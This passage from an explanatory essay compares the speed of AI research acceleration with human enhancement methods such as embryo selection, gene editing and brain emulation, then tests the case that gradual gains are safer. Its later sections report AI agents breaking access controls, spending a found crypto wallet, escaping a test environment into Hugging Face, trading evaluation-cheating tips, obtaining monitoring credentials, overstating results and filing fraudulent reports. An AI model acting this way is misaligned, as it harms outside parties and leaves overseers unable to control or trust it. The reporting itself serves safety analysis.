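Forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same small group chose the inputs for all three forecasts, and they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. In a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, AI does not do 99% of AI research and development until about 2032.

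### Measurements from 2026

Several groups tested parts of the loop directly in the autumn of 2026. In November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed how well OpenAI's models predict unseen computer code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at choosing experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method.

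| Study | Ability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Denain | Predicting unseen code after initial training | Errors falling about seven times faster since February 2026 |
| Sherburn | Choosing experiments on a set problem and interpreting them | Best model 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts |
| Owen and Bye | Inventing a training method | Best attempt reached 15% of the gain from a human method |

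Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text or code before any further refinement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's own software. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

AI did not necessarily cause the change of pace. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its initial training runs larger, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If the company solved its problems and then applied all its delayed improvements, loss would fall quickly for a while even if AI did none of the research. The test data may also be misleading.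 In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of code, and that Ord suspected the shape of the curve was a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubted this.

Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The broader indexes did not show the break that appears in the loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest this may be because some models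 make better use of the chance to write longer answers.

Sherburn's test is closer to what the loop requires. It gives the model eight open-ended problems from AI research, and the model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude. A separate AI agent, the same one in every trial, writes the code, so the test measures judgement rather than programming. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as twice as good. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best attempts by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This is direct evidence on the chip bottleneck, because a researcher who needs fewer experiments can make more progress with the same chips.

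The margin is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend also depends on the method of scoring. The leading models' scores for efficiency have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while their scores for the quality of their final results have continued to double about every 14.6 months.

Owen and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, left models more to work out than Sherburn did. They asked models to find a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published, which has an AI system learn from its own mistakes. Among the models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain after experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both overstated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew about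 the method. The test covers only one invention, but the gap between the models' results and the human method is large.

Choosing which research to pursue also seems harder for AI than carrying it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that humans would agree with the same judgements 77% of the time.

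So AI is good at experiments when someone has already chosen a problem and the results are easy to score, and much worse at inventing methods or judging ideas. The work left to people limits how much the feedback loop can speed up research. If AI did half the work of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. In this simple picture, the eightfold speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's median case would need AI to take over almost seven-eighths of the work.

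Progress also appears to have sped up across whole companies. The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive proof. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

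In a 2026 entry on the page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist disagrees about the cause, pointing out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by about the same amount in 2024, when the company began training them to reason through problems step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic may have gained from the same technique a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes a speed-up, on three of its four measures, to reasoning models. If this is right, each company had a single speed-up from a new method, whereas a feedback loop with r above 1 would produce one speed-up after another.

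### Invention and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of invention is a poor guide to how soon AI will transform the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three steps: advances in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and organisations. They expect the transformation to take decades, because the later steps are limited by how quickly human institutions change. Electricity, for example, was slow to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers around electric motors.

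The same essay discusses areas where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. Results like these give hospitals and regulators good reason to go slowly, even if the next tool is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people use a technology heavily just because they adopt it quickly. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

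More recent data support part of this argument. AI gained more than a billion users in years rather than decades, but at the end of 2025 it was still a very small part of the economy. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, roughly 0.02% of world output. But that revenue was growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Growth this fast doesn't fit a slow spread over decades unless it soon levels off. The project's forecasters expect Anthropic's growth to slow, and they note that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually reached a plateau.

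Reliability is still holding back adoption. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In software, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests, though that study used an earlier generation of models.

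AI companies have adopted AI much faster. According to METR, Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as they had before AI. Their adoption matters more for the feedback loop than adoption by hospitals or factories, because an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. It may also have good reason to accept mistakes that a hospital could not, since a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time.

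Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI research itself are therefore more relevant to the loop than their account of adoption. They note that the number of AI papers has grown exponentially without clearly speeding up progress, partly because researchers crowd around the same popular ideas. AI systems that run experiments well but rarely invent new methods might do the same, and Owen and Bye's results are consistent with this so far. If later models invent methods as well as the people they work for, slow adoption elsewhere will delay AI's effects on the economy but not stop capabilities from rising inside the companies that build it.

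## How fast human enhancement can move

Human enhancement could in principle speed up its own progress, as AI research might. People with better memories or judgement could design better enhancements, which is roughly what Good hoped specially bred men and women would do. But an AI company can test a change to a model within weeks and copy the result at once, while an altered human embryo would take about 25 years to grow into an adult researcher. Drugs and training work much sooner, but their known effects are small or narrow.

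### Drugs and training

Stimulants such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and modafinil act on chemical messengers in the brain and can make people more alert. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, found that biomedical methods typically improved performance on some laboratory tasks by 10–20%. It was unclear how much of this improvement carried over to ordinary work, or how long it lasted. Staying awake with a drug can also have a drawback, because it prevents the strengthening of memories that happens during sleep.

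Training can do far more for a single task. Bostrom and Roache mention gains of over 1,000% in memorisation, citing a 1980 experiment by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon. A student in that experiment practised recalling strings of digits for about 20 months and went from 7 digits to 79. When the researchers switched to letters, he could recall only about 6. A drug that improved general memory by 10% would help with letters too, so the smaller gain might be worth more.

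A dose takes effect within hours and a course of training takes months, but a new drug usually needs ten years or more to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. Drugs for healthy people face a further obstacle because licensing systems approve medicines that prevent or treat disease. When Bostrom and Roache wrote, every licensed drug with a possible enhancing effect had started as a treatment for a condition such as narcolepsy or attention deficit disorder. They suggested that regulators could allow any enhancer no riskier than smoking or mountain climbing, or could license users who show they understand the risks. Under such rules, a cheap and effective pill could reach millions of people within a few years, but no known drug has effects large enough for this to be a rapid capability gain.

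### Embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a great many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. They can only choose among combinations of their own genes, so the possible gain depends on how much their children would differ anyway:

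expected gain = (expected maximum of n draws) × (spread among siblings) × (accuracy of the predictor)

The expected maximum is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average one, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The spread is the standard deviation of the genetic part of the trait among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that variance, and half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, the genetic variance among siblings is about 56 and the spread is 7.5 points. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used this spread. The accuracy is the correlation between the score and the genetic part of IQ.

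| Embryos | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Gain with a perfect predictor (IQ points) | Gain with an accuracy of 0.3 (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.3 |

In embryo selection, each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Selecting the best of a thousand embryos gives only about twice the gain of selecting the best of ten, so improving the genetic predictor used to rank them matters more than increasing their number.

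The spread of 7.5 points is somewhat cautious. If genes accounted for 80% of the variance in IQ, the spread would be 9.5 points, and selecting from ten embryos with a perfect predictor would gain 14.6 points.

The accuracy of 0.3 is easier to misread because researchers usually report a score's correlation with measured IQ, which also depends on upbringing and on luck on the day of the test. The right spread for that correlation is 10.6 points, or 15 divided by the square root of 2, because scores have half as much variance among siblings as in the population. A correlation of 0.3 with measured IQ would give 4.9 points from ten embryos. The 3.5 points in the table correspond to a correlation of only 0.21 with measured IQ.

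In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) combined the genomes of Greek volunteers to simulate the embryos of 500 couples. They ranked the embryos with a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, a correlation of 0.21. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing from five, a typical yield from one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

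Even these figures may be too high, because a polygenic score that predicts differences between strangers can be less accurate for differences between siblings. Parents who carry variants associated with high test scores may also provide a home that raises test scores. The polygenic score picks up both effects, but embryos from the same couple would share the home. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (2024), this problem affects predictions of cognitive and behavioural traits much more than predictions of disease.

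Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, used non-identical twins from England and Wales to measure how much less accurately a polygenic score predicts differences within families. Among unrelated young adults, the score's correlation with general cognitive ability was 0.30. Between twins, it was 0.15 in young adulthood and 0.12 in childhood. At the twin correlations, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would give a gain of 2 to 2.4 IQ points.

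Developers of commercial scores report better results. One team found that its score was only about an eighth weaker within families, and put the score's correlation with ability among siblings at about 0.45 after correcting for the unreliability of short ability tests. That would give a gain of about 7 IQ points. The team kept its method of building the score secret, so outsiders can't verify the score's predictive power. The company Nucleus Genomics projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest embryo, the gain over an average one is half as large, again about 7 points.

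A plausible gain from ten embryos is therefore between 2 and 7 IQ points. A 2016 analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that the maximum for scores based on common genetic variants is about 9. For comparison, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average.

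These figures are also averages over many families. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even when the parents' IQs are known, the range that would contain 95% of children extends 24 to 27 points either side of the prediction. They also checked height, which scores predict much better than IQ, in real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. The highest-scoring embryo also sometimes fails to implant, and the parents have to use another.

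Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, although large effects could build up over several generations. They thought progress could be faster if scientists learned to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. A laboratory could then make eggs or sperm from the best embryo's cells, use them to produce a new batch of embryos, and select again. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as compressing several generations of selection into a fraction of one.

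Suppose each round took six months and gained 3.5 points. Five rounds would add 17.5 points in two and a half years, while five ordinary generations would take more than a century. The real gain would probably be smaller, since each round uses up some genetic variation and any errors in the score accumulate. The first children would still need about 20 years to grow up. Nobody has made this work in humans, but it is the main way a biological method could produce a large gain before anyone had seen the results of the previous one.

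Companies already sell ordinary embryo selection. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that Nucleus screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers to predict traits including height and intelligence. Professional organisations have called such claims premature and reckless, though scientists are divided, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that polygenic screening is still not standard care in fertility clinics. American companies can openly sell predictions of intelligence, but the British fertility regulator lets clinics test embryos only for serious conditions it has approved.

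Evidence on the safety of embryo screening is thin even when the aim is to avoid disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) examined scores for breast cancer risk and found usually modest differences between a couple's embryos. It recommends against using the scores alone in routine care, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

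### Heritable gene editing

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. The usual tool is CRISPR, a system taken from bacteria that uses an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. If the edit works in a newly fertilised egg, every cell of the future person carries the change, including the eggs or sperm, so that person's children can inherit it.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. This was an attempt at enhancement, since the embryos had no disease to treat. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has shown a gain in human intelligence from gene editing.

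Intelligence is hard to raise by editing embryos because thousands of genetic variants affect it, each very slightly. If each edit were worth a fifth of an IQ point, a clinic would need 50 successful edits to gain 10 points. With a 1% chance of a serious error in each edit, about 40% of the embryos would have at least one. The clinic would also need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can use variants that merely tend to be inherited along with the causal ones, but editing those would not raise intelligence.

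Genes also tend to affect more than one trait. In *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, Anomaly and Johnson give the example of a genetic change that protects against HIV and may also improve memory. That side effect would be welcome, but others might not be, and it could take a lifetime to find them.

Law and professional rules are stricter for editing embryos than for selecting them. Anomaly and Johnson quote the American Medical Association's ethics code, which reserves genetic manipulation for therapy. Since 2015 the US Congress has used a clause in the annual budget to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable changes. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. At least one American start-up, Preventive, has nevertheless raised money for research on editing embryos to prevent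 disease. If such research succeeds, the same methods could be used for enhancement.

### Brain implants

A brain implant records the electrical activity of neurons through tiny electrodes, and a computer learns which patterns go with which intended movements or words. Some implants also send signals into the brain. Trials in people have aimed to restore lost abilities. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that its system had decoded 62 words a minute from the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak clearly. That was a record for an implant, but ordinary conversation is about 160 words a minute. By September 2025 Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had put its device into 12 people, all with severe paralysis.

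A healthy person would gain little from a brain implant today, because speaking and typing already work well and don't need brain surgery. Each new generation of electrodes requires a trial, and people who want the upgrade need another operation. The software that interprets the signals can improve much faster, since a company can update it without surgery.

In theory, an implant could give someone direct use of an AI system, and the person's abilities might then improve as fast as AI does. A phone would provide most of the same gain. Bostrom and Roache observed that the most dramatic advances in effective thinking had come from outside the body, through computers, the World Wide Web and better ways of working together. To add much beyond that, an implant would have to offer something a screen cannot, such as a much faster connection, and no trial has shown such an advantage in healthy people.

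### The pace of biology

Besides the time children take to grow up, safety testing and consent also slow biological enhancement. Trials of any method have to follow people for years to detect side effects that develop slowly. Adults can volunteer for a risky drug and stop taking it, but an embryo can't consent to being edited, and the person it becomes can't reverse the edit. Anomaly and Johnson discuss whether parents can decide on the child's behalf, as they do in other matters. Where the answer is uncertain, ethics committees have good reason to refuse a trial.

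Enhancement also reaches the population slowly. In vitro fertilisation accounts for only a few per cent of births in most countries. If it accounted for 3%, and every couple who used it selected embryos for IQ and had children who scored 3.5 points higher as a result, the average for all children born that year would rise by about a tenth of a point.

Gains from human enhancement look gradual, in the sense that people could detect a problem and act before the next large step. This pace is an obstacle for writers who want to enhance humans before anyone builds much stronger AI, but it gives people worried about catastrophe some limited reassurance.

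Harm from a slow method of enhancement may also be slow to appear. Suppose clinics produce 10,000 edited children a year, and the edit has a harmful effect that appears at age 40. By then 400,000 people carry the edit, and many have children of their own. Embryo selection is safer in this respect because it uses only variants the parents already have, but choosing for one trait can still shift others.

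Parents may also decide not to wait for the evidence. Anomaly and Johnson describe traits such as height as partly positional, meaning their value depends on how much of them other people have. If other families choose taller children, a couple may feel they have to do the same, and everyone can end up taking a risk for no relative gain. If one country imposes a ban, those who can afford it may go abroad or turn to a black market. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) thinks embryo editing tightens the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution, with unclear effects on the species.

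A small change in the average can also produce a large change at the extremes. The table shows how many people in a million would have very high IQs if the population's average rose from 100 and the spread stayed the same.

| IQ above | No change | Average up 3.5 points | Average up 11.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 22,800 | 38,600 | 108,700 |
| 145 | 1,350 | 2,830 | 12,800 |
| 160 | 32 | 83 | 610 |

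A 3.5-point rise in average IQ, a difference most people wouldn't notice in a friend, would double the number of people above 145 and cut the number below 70 by more than 40%. An 11.5-point rise would multiply the number above 160 by about 19. If exceptionally able people make a large share of discoveries, including dangerous ones, research could speed up much more than the rise in the average suggests.

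The large effect at the extremes depends on wide use of embryo selection. If only 3% of children gained 3.5 IQ points, the number above 145 would rise by about 3%, and those children wouldn't start their careers for decades. The effect at the extremes is a reason to track more than the average, but it doesn't make embryo selection a rapid capability gain.

### Whole brain emulation

Most of these limits on speed would not apply to an emulated mind, because its owner could copy it like any other software, along with the original person's education and experience. Developers could also alter copies, keep the ones that performed best and repeat the process, without waiting for anyone to grow up. The altered copies might not keep the original person's values.

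Building the first whole brain emulation would be very slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) discusses the two main tasks, which are scanning a brain in enough detail and finding the rules by which its neurons process signals and change over time.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections. With current electron microscopes, scanning a whole brain would take roughly 190,000 machine-years. A newer method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the fine detail. With better optics, about 16,000 microscopes might finish the scan in a year. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that fails to record an important molecule can't scan that brain again to find it.

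Learning may be even harder to emulate. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, which is how people learn. Most existing simulations leave these changes out. An emulated person without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

Progress toward brain emulation has been modest so far. Scientists have known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but the best simulation reproduces only its basic movements and can't learn. They completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly in 2024 and don't yet have one for a mouse. Max Schons, an expert quoted in the 2026 review, gave an optimistic forecast of the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but thought this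 could be 20 to 50 years too early. The philosopher Saad (2025) also thinks detailed emulations of the human brain may be decades away.

The central argument of *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) is that whether emulation arrives suddenly depends on which part of the technology comes last. If scientists can scan and model a brain while computers are still barely fast enough, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and people will see them coming and have years to adapt while the cost falls. If computers become very cheap first, the final breakthrough in neuroscience could allow large numbers of fast emulations to appear at once. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think it would be safer for emulation to come sooner.

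Brain emulation would spread more gradually if the neuroscience were finished before computing became cheap. The 2026 review estimates that one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at up to about five times the speed of a human brain. At $50,000 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours costs $100 million, and few organisations could afford more than a handful of emulations. If the price halves every two years, the same working year costs about $100,000 after 20 years, close to a skilled worker's salary. Society would have those 20 years to adjust if emulation worked now, but if the last piece of neuroscience arrived only at the end of them, a large company could start thousands of copies in the first week.

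Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order is. The model draws random values for the computing power an emulation needs, the project's budget, future computer prices and the dates of the advances in scanning and neuroscience. An emulation arrives once the project can afford the computing power and the scanning and neuroscience are ready. Of 100,000 runs, those in which emulation arrived had a median date of 2064, and only 2.4% of them had a date before 2040.

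| Last part to arrive | Share of runs | What the arrival looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Emulations of small animals give plenty of warning, and a million dollars buys at most one human emulation |
| Neuroscience | 35% | A breakthrough may come after a long period of apparent failure, and a million dollars may buy many emulations |
| Scanning | 8% | Many emulations may be copies of a few scanned brains |

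These shares are sensitive to the model's assumptions. With older data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of runs instead of 35%, which makes a sudden arrival more likely than not. The blog post *Computing cost floor soon* objects that an earlier version of the model assumed computing costs would approach a permanent minimum by about 2040. If costs keep falling instead, computing power is less likely to hold emulation back. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of personal guesses, useful for seeing how the assumptions interact.

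Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, though less firmly, that scientists should scan brains before fully understanding how they work. Many different people might then be ready for emulation when the technology works, so the first population would be larger. This matters for access as well as speed, because a million copies of one person would give that person, or whoever owns the copies, unusual influence.

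Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. Emulations need processing time, and a thief who can steal it can run them without paying. If owners can secure their computers, Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe, and think publishing the technology would make it safer still. If computers are impossible to secure, openness could increase the danger. They lean towards the hopeful view and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

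The argument for an early and gradual arrival of emulation is weaker if advanced AI comes first, as the 2026 review predicts. Computers would probably be much cheaper by then, and AI could take over analyzing the scans and designing experiments. The review still predicts that emulation would take at least about a year after advanced AI arrives, because laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin, and a team would want to test its methods on a mouse before destroying a human brain. It also estimates that an emulation would cost far more than an AI system doing the same work, so the first emulated minds might have little effect on how fast capabilities rise.

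## The argument that gradual gains are safer

People often learn to handle a dangerous technology by making mistakes with weak versions of it. If each step is small, the early mistakes should be small too, and people can correct them before the next step. This argument for gradual capability gains has four premises:

1. Dangerous faults appear first in weaker systems or small trials.
2. The lessons from one step still hold at the next.
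3. Institutions can respond between steps.
4. People can still stop.

All four have to hold for the harm in question. For example, the power to ban a drug doesn't help if trials never show that the drug is dangerous.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI turned the argument into a company policy called iterative deployment. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes a plan to release successively more powerful systems and learn from how they behave in the real world, so that developers would face fewer situations where they have only one chance to get something right. Releases would also give governments time to write rules, and let people decide what they wanted from AI while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, although it expected the final stages to go quickly. It promised to change the policy significantly if the balance between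 the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted.

A later post, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains what the policy assumes about progress. If AI went from solving toy problems to world-changing ones in a single jump, developers could only practise by treating weak systems as if they were much more powerful. OpenAI says it did this when it held back the language model GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, disputes this history. He thinks the gradual release of GPT-2 was already an example of the iterative approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

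Iterative deployment controls how often the public gets a new model, but not how quickly models improve inside the company. Critics also object that releasing weak systems gives developers little practice with failures that only a much stronger system could cause.

### Whether faults appear early

A new drug usually goes through trials with tens of people, then hundreds, then thousands, so that a harmful one hurts few people before doctors notice. But trials can miss harms that are rare or that affect people who did not take part. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one case. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, seemed very safe in adults. It caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children before its makers withdrew it. A heritable genetic change is even harder to test, because any harm may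 take decades to appear.

At least one important kind of fault has appeared early in AI. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases, published by OpenAI by mid-October 2026, in which AI agents ignored instructions or took unauthorised actions. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet and used the money in it to finish a task. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about going ahead, but it went ahead anyway. Neither case came close to a catastrophe, but a stronger agent that ignored limits in the same way could do far more damage.

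A fault can go unnoticed. In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents that had occurred in June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. In another case, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations.

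Training can also make faults harder to see. If an automated grader gives full marks to an answer that cheats, the model becomes more likely to cheat that way again. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks there is reason to believe this happened with OpenAI's agents. If a grader catches only some kinds of cheating, training will tend to leave the model with the kinds the grader misses.

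### Whether the lessons carry over

In 2006 six healthy men in London became the first people to take TGN1412, a drug meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. They received one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, yet all six suffered organ failure. All of them survived. Scientists later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lack the molecule the drug acts on.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example from weapons testing. In 1954 the designers of an American thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. A large hydrogen device tested two years earlier had used a different fuel, so that test could not have revealed the mistake.

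AI developers face a similar problem when they judge a new model by the record of older ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from experience with the company's earlier models that its newer ones are unlikely to have hidden and severe misalignment, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. It also lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. OpenAI likewise calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

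METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the safeguards or the training. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. If they are right, the good record of these models is little reason to trust a more capable one.

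A weak model's good behaviour may only show that it could not do anything worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which begins with cases from early 2026, includes 25 in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. None of these agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. By July, OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools.

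In OpenAI's most serious incident so far, its models broke out of their test environment during tests of hacking skill and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour to AI systems' tendency to find unintended ways to earn rewards, which researchers had known about for about a decade. One early agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Researchers were still right about this tendency, but the barriers OpenAI had tested did not contain the agents, which combined several unknown software flaws and shared discoveries with other agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had never released the internal model mainly responsible, so iterative deployment could not have given any warning about it.

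### Whether small failures led to correction

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. The table combines OpenAI's own account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not learn how significant this was |
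| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared server | Security staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | None until 19 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
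| 19 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

OpenAI already used AI to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests, where it could have prevented much of this. The company later found that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. After the breach, OpenAI began to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. It also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to cover both. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those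 that need a minor investigation within 12.

These changes have not ended the misbehaviour. On 6 October an AI model OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. But OpenAI published that case within ten days, whereas it had taken months to discover or disclose most earlier ones.

The small failures in May and June therefore led to far less correction than the large one in July. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had treated misalignment largely as a research question until it affected the outside world. Security experts told Axios that basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI accepts part of the blame but says capabilities grew faster than it expected. If companies act only after a failure harms outsiders, gradual gains help only when such a failure comes before one that is too large to recover from.

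### Whether institutions can keep up

Drug regulators can delay the next step until they have responded to the previous one. For example, a company has to show them results from small trials before it can sell a drug to millions of people. AI developers, by contrast, mostly set their own pace.

In December 2026 the US Congress was considering the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Meanwhile, on 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier.

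| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI staff pause an activity after a top-priority alert, unless they can show it is a false alarm | 30 minutes (target) |
| Google releases four models | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI goes from first seeing agents reach the internet to stopping the tests | About 8 weeks |
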